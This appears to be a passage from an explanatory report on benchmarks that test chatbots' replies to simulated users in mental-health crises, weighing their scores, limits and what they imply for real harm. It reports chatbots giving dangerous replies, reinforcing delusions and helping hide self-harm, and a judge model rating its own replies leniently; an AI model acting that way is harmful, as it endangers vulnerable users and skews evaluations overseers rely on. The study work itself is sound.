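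The most favourable results come from *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), which tested 33 models in 125 configurations on 200 scenarios involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no risk at all. The best models scored above 95 out of 100 on handling risk. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, almost 99, yet it received at least one red flag in 48% of its conversations in the comparison by Liao and colleagues. Both results can be right, because one bad reply barely lowers an average over dozens of items but can be enough to give a conversation a red flag.

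K-Bench's scenarios are private so that developers can't train models on them. SIM-VAIL's conversations are public, so a future model could do well on the test partly because it was trained on them.

The tests support the claim that companies have reduced bad replies to vulnerable users since GPT-4o. Newer models aren't automatically safer, though, since Grok 4 was no safer than Grok 3. The tests also can't show how much of the improvement came from safety training, because much else changes between models. The teen-aware prompt is better evidence that a safeguard can prevent many bad replies, because nothing else changed in that test, but this safeguard was a written instruction rather than training.

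No test covers the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, which all came out in November 2026. SAFE-Teen comes closest, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7. Nature Medicine published SIM-VAIL in August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, but the nine models it tested all date from 2025 or earlier.

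### From a failure rate to a number of injuries

Weilnhammer and colleagues write that at the scale of a population, "even a modest per-conversation risk floor is consequential". Any small rate matters at that scale, but the word "floor" is more doubtful. They chose it because 30 profiles can't cover every way in which real people are ill. But their simulated users were trying to provoke failures, which most real users aren't, so the rate in ordinary use could be lower. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns against reading the results as estimates of how often such interactions occur in ordinary use.

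We also don't know how closely a simulated user in crisis resembles a real one. In SIM-VAIL, 27 doctors gave the simulated messages 4.15 out of 5 for realism. Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated patients with 50 real conversations, but those came from studies that had excluded anyone at risk, so we learn little from the comparison about how people write when they are suicidal. No teenagers reviewed the simulated teenagers in SAFE-Teen. *SimAI* (2026) tested chatbots on 42 simulated users prone to psychosis, but left it to future work to establish whether such findings apply to real conversations.

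Tests with simulated users could overstate or understate the harm. A real teenager might give up after one refusal instead of pressing the chatbot seven times. But real users come back for months, and the app may remember what they wrote. When Moore and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the old chat histories again through the API, 50% of its replies showed delusion-linked behaviour, compared with 86% of the original replies. They had deliberately picked histories with bad original replies, which explains some of the gap. They suggest that features of the real product, such as memory, may also have contributed.

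The scores are uncertain too. In SIM-VAIL, two doctors who rated the same reply agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41). In K-Bench, clinicians agreed 98% of the time on basic clinical judgement but only 66% of the time on how severe a suicide risk was. The SAFE-Teen judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the majority of clinicians in 91% of cases, but most of these concerned whether a criterion applied, and Mock and colleagues could compare actual ratings of replies in just 58 cases. The judge was also one of the 18 chatbots under test, and Weilnhammer and colleagues found that models rate their own replies more leniently than other models do.

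Most importantly, the tests count bad replies, not injuries. Claude failed a criterion when it wrote that the 16-year-old probably had PTSD, but that guess might have led a real teenager to see a doctor, frightened them needlessly or made no difference. Helping someone hide self-harm is far more dangerous, but both count as failures.

To get from a failure rate to a number of serious harms, we would have to multiply three things. All the values in this table are invented, though none is absurd:

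| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable people who confide in a chatbot in a year | 3 million | 12 million |
| Share who get a dangerous reply | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that the reply leads to a serious harm that would not otherwise have happened | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| **Extra serious harms a year** | **1.5** | **6,000** |

The answers differ by a factor of 4,000. Tests with simulated users can narrow only the second row, and even a perfect test would leave a 400-fold range. They can't narrow the third row, which matters most, because simulated users can't be harmed.

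If a new model halved the figure in the second row and the other two stayed the same, the number of harms would also halve. That could mean 3,000 fewer harms or less than one fewer. If the model eliminated only the mildest failures, harm would fall by less than half.
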